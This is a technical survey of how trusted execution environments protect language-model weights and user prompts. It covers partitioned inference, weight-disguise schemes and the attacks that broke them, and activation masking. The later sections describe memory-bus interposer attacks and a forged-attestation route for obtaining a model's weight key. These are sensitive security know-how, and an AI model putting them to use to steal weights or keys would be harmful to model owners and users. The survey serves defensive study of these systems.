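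Attackers can do harm with query access alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the summarised reasoning that commercial models return is enough to train a copy that performs about as well as one trained on their full reasoning. If protecting some of the weights works as well as shielding all of them, the exposed weights give a thief nothing beyond what they could learn by querying the model.

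Researchers often run a second test, membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. This test matters to a hospital that trains on patient records, even if nobody wants to copy its model.

### How TensorShield selects tensors

Testing every possible combination of tensors would take far too long. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, give each tensor a score instead and simulate the theft only to decide where to stop. The score has two factors:

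score = average contribution per weight × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The first factor estimates how much the tensor's latest updates reduced the model's errors during training. Averaging over the tensor's weights keeps large tensors from scoring higher just because of their size. For the second factor, Sun and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. They compare the maps for the same tensor in the private and public models. If the maps look alike, a thief can get nearly the same tensor from the public model.

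In a made-up example, one tensor has a contribution of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. A second tensor has a contribution of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28 and gets protection first despite its lower contribution.

TensorShield then works down the ranking:

1. It shields the highest-scoring tensors and simulates a theft using the rest.
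2. It adds tensors until the thief's accuracy is at most one percentage point above the accuracy under full shielding. If a query-only copy reaches 60%, the target is 61%.
3. It trims the protected share of each chosen layer for as long as the target still holds.
4. It ranks the intermediate results that pass between tensors by how much they reveal about membership in the training data, and hides only the worst ones when they cross the boundary.
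5. It times each operation on the actual device and assigns it to the fastest permitted place. A sensitive tensor can run in the TEE, or on the normal processor or GPU in disguised form.

Simulating a theft is slow because the copy normally needs about 100 rounds of training. Sun and colleagues noticed that the copy's early progress predicts its final accuracy, so they stop training it after at most 20 rounds.

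TensorShield was tested with four image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16) on four sets of images, using a HiKey960 phone development board and a Raspberry Pi. It was compared with an unprotected model, four partial schemes and two full ones. The partial schemes shielded the first layers, the last layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear operations. Of the full schemes, Occlumency runs everything in the TEE, and GroupCover sends disguised layers to the GPU.

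On the phone board, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency and 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover. The often-quoted maximum of 25.35 times comes from a single case against GroupCover. On the Raspberry Pi, which had no usable GPU, the averages fell to 2.11 and 1.74 times, respectively. Compared with full shielding, model-stealing accuracy was 1.03 times as high, and membership inference was no more successful.

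For ResNet18 on one image dataset, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough, while shielding the last four layers failed even though they held over 85% of the weights. This is good evidence that which weights are shielded matters more than how many, at least against this attacker.

However, Sun and colleagues chose which tensors to protect by simulating much the same attack that they later used to test the result. They showed that protecting those tensors stops that attack, but a thief with a different method might benefit from tensors that scored low. Some of the models were also weak, which left less to steal. For example, a ResNet18 was 43% accurate on the hardest images. For larger images, TensorShield runs its sensitive tensors on the GPU in disguised form, so its security there depends on the disguise.

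TensorShield can't yet handle language models, and Sun and colleagues leave that to future work. Their scoring method would need at least one change, because it uses Grad-CAM, which maps regions of an image.

### SecureInfer and TZ-LLM

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) divides a language model by type of operation, based on earlier research on attacks rather than scores for individual tensors. The enclave handles the attention projections (the matrices that produce queries, keys and values), the attention calculation, the feed-forward layers, and any LoRA adapters (the small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds). The GPU handles the embedding table and simple operations such as additions and activation functions.

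This selects nearly all the weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices make up about 2.9 GB of each layer's 3.2 GB, so the enclave would have to handle about 370 GB of weights. The paper also describes the GPU doing the heavy multiplications on encrypted data, which would help explain the speed, but its placement list leaves few large matrices for the GPU to multiply.

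The test model, a LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers, produced 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 17.40 on an unprotected GPU and 1.81 entirely inside the enclave. Nayan and colleagues ran it on a Core i9-14900KF, a desktop processor from a line that no longer includes SGX, so the enclave may have been simulated. If it was, the timings are weak evidence of performance on real hardware.

A bigger problem is that the security test doesn't show whether the enclave helps. The attacker sent 1,000 queries and trained a copy on the answers, without looking at anything on the GPU. With SecureInfer's defences on, the copy matched 56% of the original's tokens, compared with 83% without them. Moving a calculation into an enclave doesn't change its answer, so the drop must have come from SecureInfer's other defence, which slightly randomises the outputs and could also be used by a model running entirely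 outside an enclave.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole model with TrustZone, the TEE built into most phone processors. It avoids the usual slowdown by letting the TEE use the phone's NPU. Ordinary apps also need the NPU, so the normal operating system keeps its full driver of about 60,000 lines. The TEE adds a driver of about 1,000 lines that takes over only while a protected job runs. The TEE also borrows memory when a request arrives, and loads and decrypts later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones.

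The tests used four 8-bit models, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion, on a board with 16 GB of memory. Compared with an unprotected system that also loaded the weights from storage for each request, the protected system took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it could take several times longer to produce the first token on short prompts, though keeping some of the weights in protected memory between requests reduces the delay.

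| Design | What it shields | Models tested | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorShield | The highest-scoring tensors, about 8% of weights in one case | Four image classifiers | 4.3 and 5.9 times as fast as two full-protection schemes, on average |
| SecureInfer | Attention, feed-forward layers and adapters | Four-layer LLaMA-2 | About half the speed of an unprotected GPU |
| TZ-LLM | The whole model | Four language models, 1.1 to 8 billion parameters | 1.3–4.9% slower than unprotected after the first token |

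The hardware differs too much for an exact comparison, but TZ-LLM undermines the other two papers' assumption that full protection must be slow. It was slow because the TEE couldn't use an accelerator, and TZ-LLM brings the accelerator inside the TEE. *ASGARD*, another design for phone-type chips, does the same and reports almost no slowdown. TZ-LLM's weakness is that TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. The paper therefore excludes physical attacks, even though the phone's owner has physical access to the device.

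### What the exposed layers give away

The most damaging evidence against partitioning came early. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five types and tested one of each with the settings its designers recommended:

| What the TEE shields | Thief's accuracy relative to query-only |
|---|---|
| The last layer | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 |
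| A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 3.76 |
| Non-linear operations, with the other layers disguised | 4.28 |
| Nothing | 4.28 |

Even the best of these let the thief close roughly 84% of the gap. The design that disguised its exposed layers did no better on average than no protection, and Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of its disguised weights.

The designers had tested their schemes against thieves who didn't start from a public model. Starting from one changes the result because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a network's weights close to their original values. The thief can copy the exposed weights, use public weights as a rough substitute for the hidden ones, and briefly train the combined model so that the two sets work together.

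Shielding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no general rule for how many are enough. For AlexNet, a small network, protecting the last layers worked as well as full shielding on two image datasets once the TEE did 39% of the computation, but on two others the TEE had to do all of it. An owner would have to run the attack on each model to learn how many layers to shield, a process that TensorShield essentially automates.

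They trace the problem to the owner fine-tuning the whole model on private data before partitioning it. Fine-tuning changes every layer, so no partition made afterwards can cleanly separate the private information.

### Disguising the exposed weights

In many designs for language models, the GPU has to hold the large matrices, so the TEE first alters the weights to try to make them useless to a thief. It shuffles, rescales or otherwise changes them, keeps the key, and uses it to correct the GPU's results. The alterations have to be simple, because undoing thorough ones would take the TEE as long as doing the multiplication itself.

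This simplicity keeps causing failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found a weakness common to these lightweight schemes. They proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, and argued that breaking it would be as hard as solving a well-studied problem in cryptography. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed in August that the argument doesn't hold, and broke ArrowCloak using only the disguised weights and the public model, without sending any queries. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4–99.5% of inputs.

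A stronger version of ArrowCloak's disguise reduced the damage. On a task that classifies text as positive or negative, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 96% to 48%, about what guessing would give. But the stronger disguise also requires the TEE to store and correct more, and the scheme was attractive mainly because it avoided such work.

LoRO's weight disguise also appeared secure when published but failed a later test. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reported that a thief's copy was 0.94 times as accurate as one made with query-only access. Inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times when everything ran in the TEE. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues included the disguise in a test of five published schemes and a combination of their techniques. Across BERT, an image model and two small Qwen models, the thief's rebuilt copies averaged 90.0–90.6%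 accuracy, depending on the scheme. Fully exposed models averaged 91.1% and query-only copies 62.5%, so the thief closed at least 96% of that gap under every scheme.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a fix, which brought the average down to 62.2%, about the query-only level. On one task, though, the thief still reached 67% with the disguised weights, compared with 51% without them. They tested the fix only against their existing attack, unchanged, and ArrowCloak looked just as good against the attack it was designed to stop. They say they don't claim the fix is secure in general.

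### Replies from the defenders

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their critique, partitions the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE, so the GPU's weights contain nothing private. In their tests, the thief's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the query-only level. This is slightly worse than full shielding, which they claim to match, but the excess is only about 7% of the gap. TEESlice also needed less than a tenth of the earlier designs' computation in the TEE. The owner has to train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice can't protect an existing model.

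For language models, the private additions are usually LoRA adapters. Keeping all of them in the TEE causes a lot of traffic between the TEE and the GPU. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures which adapters would help a thief most and shields only those. This again requires choosing which weights to protect, since the exposed adapters also contain the results of private training.

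Researchers are also still working on better disguises. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues agree with much of the criticism. They describe existing schemes as either secure but slow, because they call on the TEE too often, or fast but insecure, and present SLIM as both secure and fast. Given what happened with ArrowCloak and LoRO, an owner would be wise to wait until other researchers have tried to break SLIM before relying on it.

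Defenders of partitioning can also point out that many devices offer no better option. Liu and colleagues note that mature GPU TEEs exist mainly on recent NVIDIA server chips. On other hardware, an owner may have to choose between a leaky partition and no protection. That choice rarely arises in data centres with newer GPUs, because full protection usually adds little overhead there.

### Models with no public base

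Nearly all these results come from small models fine-tuned from public ones. A frontier model trained from scratch differs in ways that help both attackers and defenders.

The published attacks depend on a public model, which the thief doesn't have in this case. The thief therefore has no rough substitute for the hidden layers and nothing to compare the disguised weights with. This protection may fail if the developer has released the weights of a closely related model or lost them to an earlier theft, because the thief could use that model as a base.

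Without a public model, the defender loses at least as much as the attacker. Half of TensorShield's score measures how much a tensor differs from a public model, so every tensor would count as new. TEESlice needs a public model to put on the GPU. Shielding only the adapters would leave the entire base model exposed, which in this case is the secret.

The exposed weights are also worth far more in a frontier model than in a fine-tuned public model, where most of what the GPU holds is close to something the thief could download. Every exposed weight in a frontier model is a product of the expensive training run. If protecting 8% of the weights were enough for Llama 3.1 405B, as it was for one ResNet18, the TEE would hold about 32 GB and the operator could read the other 373 GB. That is 92% of the weights, far more than the 1% that RAND doubts would be much use to anyone.

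A thief would still have to train replacements for the missing 32 billion parameters. That would probably cost much less than training the whole model, because the other layers are already trained and would guide the training of the new ones. None of these studies measured the cost at this scale. They also simulated thieves with few resources, often about a thousand training examples or fewer, while the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion.

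Some evidence suggests that rules learned on small models don't transfer to larger ones. Earlier work on small models had shielded only the output layer. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied five language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and found that shielding only the output layer fails for large language models, because a thief can train a working replacement for it from queries. Shielding the same number of layers near the input gave better protection. An owner could start with those layers, although Huang and colleagues wanted customers to be able to adapt the exposed layers, so they accepted from the start that most of the model would be readable.

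Attackers can also recover disguised weights when there is no public base model to compare them to. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked designs in which the TEE hides its data with random-looking noise. Generating fresh noise for every request would be too slow, so the TEE mixes new noise from a small stock prepared in advance. Reusing the stock leaks enough for an observer to recover the secret key and then the weights. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for Llama 3 8B, and Saini and colleagues show that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

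## Keeping prompts hidden when computation leaves the trusted hardware

Partitioned inference can expose the user's prompt as well as the owner's weights. Even if the prompt reaches the TEE over a secure channel, the operator can read whatever the TEE then passes to an ordinary accelerator. The accelerator receives the activations and perhaps the KV cache, which the model computes from the prompt, but not the text itself.

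### Recovering text from activations

A language model mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's embedding, layer by layer. In the first layer of a model like Llama, the value vectors that go into the KV cache are computed before any mixing, so the same token always produces the same value vector. An operator who has the weights can identify the token from that vector.

Mixing makes prompt tokens only slightly harder to recover from activations. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an existing attack called TokenInfer, a small classifier that learns to match activations to tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the attack recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens across four sets of text, including patient notes. It recovered 98–99% of tokens from layer 1, 93–94% from layer 5, and 83–84% from layer 10. Earlier work on the attack treats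 40% as enough for a plausible reconstruction, so protecting only the first ten layers would achieve little.

TokenInfer had an advantage because its training texts came from the same collections as the private prompts. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only 1,800 general texts and tested it on instructions from a different dataset. The attacker still recovered about 72% of the tokens from the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. One prompt began "Extract the ingredients in bee pollen from the text", and the attacker's version of that line lacked only the first "the". When GPT-5.4 tidied the reconstructions, the share of correct tokens in them rose from 72% to 89%.

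An owner can try to protect only the most sensitive weights. There is no obvious subset of activations that would be enough to protect a prompt, because the activations in every layer are computed from it.

### Hiding the input to a linear layer

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, proposed letting the accelerator work on disguised activations. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices. This is a linear operation, which means that multiplying a sum gives the sum of the separate products. If x is the private input, W the weights and r a random mask, then:

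W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

The TEE picks r and computes Wr before the request arrives. It then sends x + r to the accelerator, receives W(x + r), and subtracts Wr to get Wx. The accelerator does the multiplication without access to x.

Slalom uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a chosen prime. If the prime is 31, 31 becomes 0 and 33 becomes 2. Suppose a layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 4x₂ from the private input (5, 3).

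1. In advance, the TEE picks the mask (28, 9). It computes 2 × 28 + 9 = 65, which wraps to 3, and 3 × 28 + 4 × 9 = 120, which wraps to 27. It stores (3, 27).
2. It adds the mask to the input. 5 + 28 = 33 wraps to 2, and 3 + 9 = 12, so it sends (2, 12).
3. The accelerator computes 2 × 2 + 12 = 16 and 3 × 2 + 4 × 12 = 54, which wraps to 23. It returns (16, 23).
4. The TEE subtracts the stored values. 16 − 3 = 13, and 23 − 27 = −4, which wraps to 27.

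Without a mask, the layer gives 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 27, the same answer.

Wrapping makes the mask secure. Without it, a large sum would suggest a large input. The TEE picks each mask value from 0 to 30 with equal probability, so with wrapping, every masked value is equally likely whatever the input is. The 2 that the accelerator receives could come from an input of 5 with a mask of 28, an input of 6 with a mask of 27, and so on.

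Activations and weights are fractions, so Slalom multiplies them by 256 and rounds to whole numbers. It does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2<sup>24</sup> − 3, which is large enough that the true results never wrap around. The rounding reduced the accuracy of the image classifiers tested by less than 0.5%.

The TEE can also check the accelerator's answers cheaply, using a method that Freivalds published in 1977. It picks secret multipliers, say 1 and 2, and combines the layer's two formulas in advance:

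1 × (2x₁ + x₂) + 2 × (3x₁ + 4x₂) = 8x₁ + 9x₂

For the input (5, 3) this gives 67, which wraps to 5. The outputs 13 and 27 pass the check because 13 + 2 × 27 is also 67. If the accelerator had returned 14 as the first output, the sum would wrap to 6 and the check would fail. The check needs one multiplication for each input and each output instead of one for each weight. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, that is about 33,000 multiplications instead of 268 million. With Slalom's settings, a server has less than a one in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the checks in a 50-layer network.

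### Where masking fails

Masking doesn't work for non-linear steps. Suppose a step squares its input, the input is 3 and the mask is 4. The accelerator returns (3 + 4)² = 49, and subtracting 4² leaves 33 instead of 9. The extra 24 is 2 × 3 × 4, which depends on the private input, so the TEE can't prepare it in advance. Normalization, activation functions and softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions) have the same problem. Slalom runs non-linear steps inside the TEE, which takes little computation for an image classifier. In VGG16, these steps make up about 1.5% of the computation.

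Language models are harder because of attention, which multiplies queries by keys. Both come from the prompt, so both need masks:

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The two middle terms depend on private data, so a TEE that follows Slalom has to compute attention itself and hold the whole KV cache.

### The price of fresh masks

The TEE can't offload the computation of Wr to the accelerator, because that would reveal r. It has to do the multiplication itself, so masking only moves this work to an earlier time. Slalom ran 4 to 11 times as fast as a network run entirely inside an SGX enclave, but this excludes the work done in advance. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the approach for data that arrives at irregular intervals. A busy chat service has few quiet periods in which to prepare masks and would soon run out of them.

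The stored corrections also take a lot of space. In each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a token passes through seven weight matrices, which together output 157,696 numbers. At 4 bytes per number:

157,696 × 126 layers × 4 bytes = 79.5 MB per token

A 32,768-token prompt needs 2.6 TB of corrections to protect 129 KB of text. The TEE can regenerate the masks from a short secret seed, but it has to store the corrections, which Slalom encrypts and keeps in ordinary memory or on disk.

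Reusing masks would avoid most of this overhead, but it would reveal the differences between inputs. If the TEE reused the mask (28, 9) for the input (6, 3), the accelerator would receive (3, 12) after (2, 12). The operator would learn that the first number in the input had risen by 1 and the second hadn't changed. If the operator knew one of the inputs, perhaps because it had sent that prompt itself, it could calculate the other.

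Mixing new masks from a small stock has a similar flaw. If every mask is a multiple of (1, 2), the operator can cancel it by doubling the first masked number and subtracting the second. For the input (5, 3), the result is always 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. Saini and colleagues exploited this weakness in the attack on precomputed noise described earlier. With a stock of ten vectors, the masks for an activation of 14,336 numbers in Llama 3 8B can vary in only ten directions, which leaves the rest of the activation exposed.

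They also measured the delay that leads designers to take this shortcut. With fresh noise for one matrix per layer, an SGX enclave took 187 seconds to produce the first token of a reply to a 128-token prompt, compared with 3.61 seconds with a small stock of noise.

### Talaria

In Talaria, a system built by Huang and colleagues, the GPU helps prepare the corrections. A confidential VM, which the user verifies by attestation, holds the prompt, the reply and the KV cache. An ordinary GPU holds the weights and multiplies by them. Talaria also keeps the weights out of the VM in case the user tries to copy the model.

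During setup, the VM sends the GPU a set of base vectors, and the GPU multiplies them by the weights and returns the products. For each token, the VM makes a mask by mixing the base vectors in random proportions that it keeps secret from the GPU. It mixes the products in the same proportions to get the correction.

Huang and colleagues tested six models, from Qwen3 0.6B to Llama 3 70B, against three published attacks. Besides TokenInfer, they used TokenInv, which searches for text that would produce the observed activations, and SentenceInv, which trains a text generator to rebuild the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, Talaria cut TokenInfer's accuracy from 97.56% to 1.34% for prompts and to 1.25% for replies. On one dataset of image-generation prompts, TokenInv recovered 0.45% of tokens. SentenceInv isn't scored by token, and its reconstructions had a similarity of 0.44 to the originals on a scale where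 1 means identical. (That number is hard to interpret, partly because the model the paper cites for measuring similarity is for Italian.)

They also tested SPD, a scheme from the researchers behind Petridish. Like Petridish, it leaves replies exposed, and TokenInfer recovered 97.51% of their tokens.

However, Talaria's masks also come from a limited set of base vectors. The set must contain fewer vectors than an activation has values, or the VM could calculate the weights from the products. By default it contains half as many, so the masks cover only half of the possible directions. Anyone who knows the base vectors, as the GPU's operator does, can cancel the mask and read the activation exactly along the other half. According to the paper's security analysis, masks must cover every direction, but an appendix states that Talaria's don't and describes this as a deliberate trade-off.

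Huang and colleagues ran TokenInfer on the exposed half, and it recovered only 1.24% of tokens in the image-generation prompts. This is weak reassurance, because the attack was probably badly suited to this data. It recovered 96.87% of tokens with no masks but only 6.35% when masks covered just 1% of the directions, a loss that should hardly matter to a good attacker. Half of an activation with 4,096 values is 2,048 exact numbers, which is far more information than the 17 bits needed to pick one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256. An attack designed for Talaria could probably recover far more tokens, especially from the first layer.

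The paper plots Talaria's latency but doesn't state its slowdown compared with unprotected inference. In the plots, Talaria is faster than SPD and faster than giving each user a separate protected copy of the model. It also needs less protected memory than a separate copy, 8.30 GB instead of 16.24 GB for a 256-token input. Talaria may not reduce the VM's arithmetic much. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, making one token's mask and its correction takes 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 multiplications, the same number as multiplying by the weights directly.

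The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a single copy of the model that serves everyone inside a confidential VM with confidential GPUs. The test machine's GPUs support this setup, and Asad and Grunseid measured losses of only a few percent for it on tuned software. Users would have to trust the shared inference program with their text, but Talaria's VM also runs software that the provider chose.

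### Calibrated noise in SpliTEE

SpliTEE splits the model in much the same way, between an Intel TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU, but replaces Slalom's masks with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what an observer can learn about one item in a dataset. The designer works out how much the visible numbers could change if that item changed, then adds enough noise to obscure the difference. In SpliTEE, the items are the tokens in a prompt, and the visible numbers are the activations sent to the GPU.

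A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the amount of noise, with smaller values meaning more noise and better privacy:

size of the noise = largest possible change / ε

For example, if the layer's learned scaling factors are all 1, the paper's formula gives a largest possible change of about 825 for a normalized activation in Llama 3.2 3B. The activation's values are typically around 1, so at ε = 1 the noise is hundreds of times larger than the data.

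The TEE prepares the noise and its correction in advance, as in Slalom, and subtracts the correction afterwards. Rounding can still change the reply, because computers keep a limited number of digits. With four digits, 1.234 + 825.0 becomes 826.2, and subtracting 825.0 leaves 1.2. Larger noise loses more digits. One matrix in each layer needed so much noise that the rounding errors drastically changed the output, so SpliTEE keeps that multiplication in the TEE.

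Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared 100 replies from a protected Llama 3.2 3B with those of the unprotected model. The second column of the table below follows from the definition of ε, assuming that the operator knows a token is one of two equally likely words and sees one noisy activation of it.

| ε | Operator's best chance of picking the right word | Identical replies | Similarity in meaning |
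|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.08 | 52% | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 69% | 84% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom's masks | 50% | 0% | 93.1% |

The formal guarantee ensures almost no privacy at the settings that leave every reply unchanged. Even ε = 1 gives weaker protection across a whole token, because the GPU receives 84 noisy activations per token, from three different inputs in each of 28 layers. ε grows with the square root of that number, to about 9.2. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their stated guarantee covers only one offloaded operation, and say that covering all of them would take an overwhelming amount of noise.

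The case for SpliTEE therefore rests on its tests, which gave better results. At ε = 1, only 13% of the tokens in the attacker's reconstructions were correct, even after the attacker trained on noisy data. Two unrelated prompts from the test set share 22% of their tokens on average, so the reconstructions were useless. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 and began to work only at 2,500. This makes sense because SpliTEE sets the noise for the worst case, and real activations differ by much less. But the attacker never combined data from different layers, as a real operator could, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

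The comparison with Slalom is less convincing. The paper adapts Slalom with the 8-bit rounding that Slalom's designers chose for image classifiers, and describes the resulting accuracy loss as something that can't be tuned. Keeping more bits and using a larger prime could in principle reduce the loss, though this would slow the system down.

SpliTEE was up to 43% faster than this version of Slalom and about twice as fast as running the whole model in TDX on a CPU. It was 8.4 times slower than an unprotected GPU, not counting the time spent preparing noise in advance. Batan Arachchige and colleagues justify the split partly by saying that only one high-end GPU supports confidential computing. NVIDIA now offers it on several, so SpliTEE makes more sense for providers with older GPUs.

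### Attention outside the TEE

*Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes TwinShield, which also moves attention and softmax to the GPU. TwinShield aims to protect both the data and the model. About 87% of the computation runs on GPUs, and Xue and colleagues report speeds 4.0 to 6.1 times those of earlier approaches.

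For linear layers, TwinShield masks inputs as Slalom does. According to Batan Arachchige and colleagues, it protects attention and softmax data by multiplying the values by secret numbers and shuffling them. They call this part ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and note that it has no security proof. They are promoting a competing design, but their concern is reasonable because shuffling hides only each value's position, and scaling by a single number preserves the ratios between values. Simple transformations of this kind have repeatedly failed to protect weights.

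| Scheme | Whom it distrusts | What the accelerator sees | Do outputs change? | Are the weights hidden from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | An operator that may also tamper with results | Fully masked inputs and plaintext weights | Slightly, from rounding | No |
| Talaria | An operator that follows the protocol, and users who might copy the model | Partly masked inputs and plaintext weights | No, in the tests | No |
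| SpliTEE | An operator that follows the protocol | Noisy inputs and plaintext weights | In 16 of 100 replies at ε = 1 | No |
| TwinShield | An operator that may also tamper with results | Masked inputs, and scaled and shuffled attention data | Accuracy falls by up to 1.9% | Yes, by design |

Slalom, Talaria and SpliTEE suit a company that runs its own model and wants to prove that it can't read its customers' prompts. A developer that used them on rented GPUs would expose its weights to the GPUs' owner.

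Talaria and SpliTEE also assume that the operator reads data but never changes it, on the grounds that a provider caught cheating would lose its customers. That argument doesn't apply to an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. SpliTEE leaves out Slalom's check on the results, so its TEE wouldn't detect it if an intruder altered them.

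## Known failures of the hardware boundary

Every design described so far, whether it protects a whole server or a few tensors, depends on a TEE that the operator can't break into. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the main TEEs for server processors. Some attacks require installing a device in the machine, while others need only an administrator's login. The worst let an attacker forge attestations, which can do more damage than reading one machine's memory.

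### Devices on the memory bus

The physical attacks put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory modules. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the bus could follow an enclave's memory accesses, because the addresses travel unencrypted. Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

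Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, a 2025 attack that uses an interposer costing under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The device makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that the processor doesn't guard. An earlier attack based on the same idea needed only brief access to the memory modules. In a dissertation on these attacks, Wilke describes using the earlier one to forge AMD attestation reports. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check memory at boot, but these checks can't catch an interposer that behaves normally until the machine is running. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

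WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, rely only on observing traffic on the memory bus. WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory and extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, which exposed Intel's TDX and AMD's Zen 5 processors to the attack.

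All three attacks exploit the address-based encryption that Intel and AMD use on servers, which produces the same ciphertext whenever the same value is written to the same address. An observer with a dictionary of these ciphertexts can recognise the values a program uses while signing, and so work out the signing key. TEE.fail extracted an Intel key from a single signature. The first version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires a new encryption engine in the processor. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't provide one.

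These attacks are badly suited to copying a whole model. A dictionary of ciphertexts works for repeated values that the attacker can predict, and most 16-byte blocks of weights are neither repeated nor predictable. Weights may still leak in other ways. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of TEE failures, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. The TEE.fail equipment also monitors only one memory channel at a time, so its user needs both control of the host's operating system and access to the hardware, which an operator has.

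Keys are small, and an attacker who has them may not need anything else. On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. This matters to the dispute about binding attestations to TLS connections because the published attacks require the server's private key. Stealing such a key now takes under $1,000 of equipment and access to the machine.

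### What a stolen attestation key can do

Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a server with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched machine. With that key they could sign attestations for software running outside any TEE. Suppose a thief with such a key, and a copy of the encrypted weights, contacts the model owner's key-release service:

| What the service checks | Result |
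|---|---|
| The signature traces back to Intel | Passes, because the key is genuine |
| The firmware is current | Passes, because the key came from a patched machine |
| The measurement is on the approved list | Passes, because the thief copies an approved value into the report |
| The report contains the service's nonce | Passes, because the thief includes it |
| The report contains the VM's public key | Passes, because the thief inserts its own |
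| A GPU in confidential mode has signed a report | Passes, if the thief can get one from a genuine GPU elsewhere |
| The processor is on a list of known machines | Fails, unless the key came from a listed machine |

The service then encrypts the data key for the thief, who decrypts the weights in ordinary memory. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief needs only one second-hand machine and no access to the owner's servers, so guards at the owner's data centre don't help.

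Chuang and colleagues passed the checks of a chat interface for language models whose workload ran without any protection. They did this without breaking NVIDIA's signatures, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. A GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The verifier relies on the processor's attestation to confirm that this GPU serves the VM it is connected to, so forging the processor's attestation removes that assurance.

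Users are exposed in the same way, because a client that performs every check before sending a prompt would still connect to the impostor. A public log of software releases wouldn't help, since the impostor reports a measurement that appears in the log. The impostor sees only the prompts that people send to it, but releasing the weight key even once exposes the model permanently.

The remedies add a check that an attacker can't pass with a stolen key alone. A service can keep a list of processors it knows are in secure buildings and accept only those, or it can require proof of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting both. However, somebody trustworthy has to vouch for each building, and the list doesn't protect against an operator who extracts the key from a listed machine.

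Research designs are often no better protected. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 accelerator TEEs and found that most lack features needed for correct attestation and many have no memory encryption to resist physical attacks.

### Attacks from the host's software

An administrator can also defeat AMD's SEV-SNP without opening the server. SEV-SNP uses an ownership table to keep the hypervisor away from a VM's pages, and the table protects itself the same way, but only once it has been set up. A separate security processor handles the setup, but Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, found a gap during this phase. One 8-byte write at the right moment is enough to corrupt the table.

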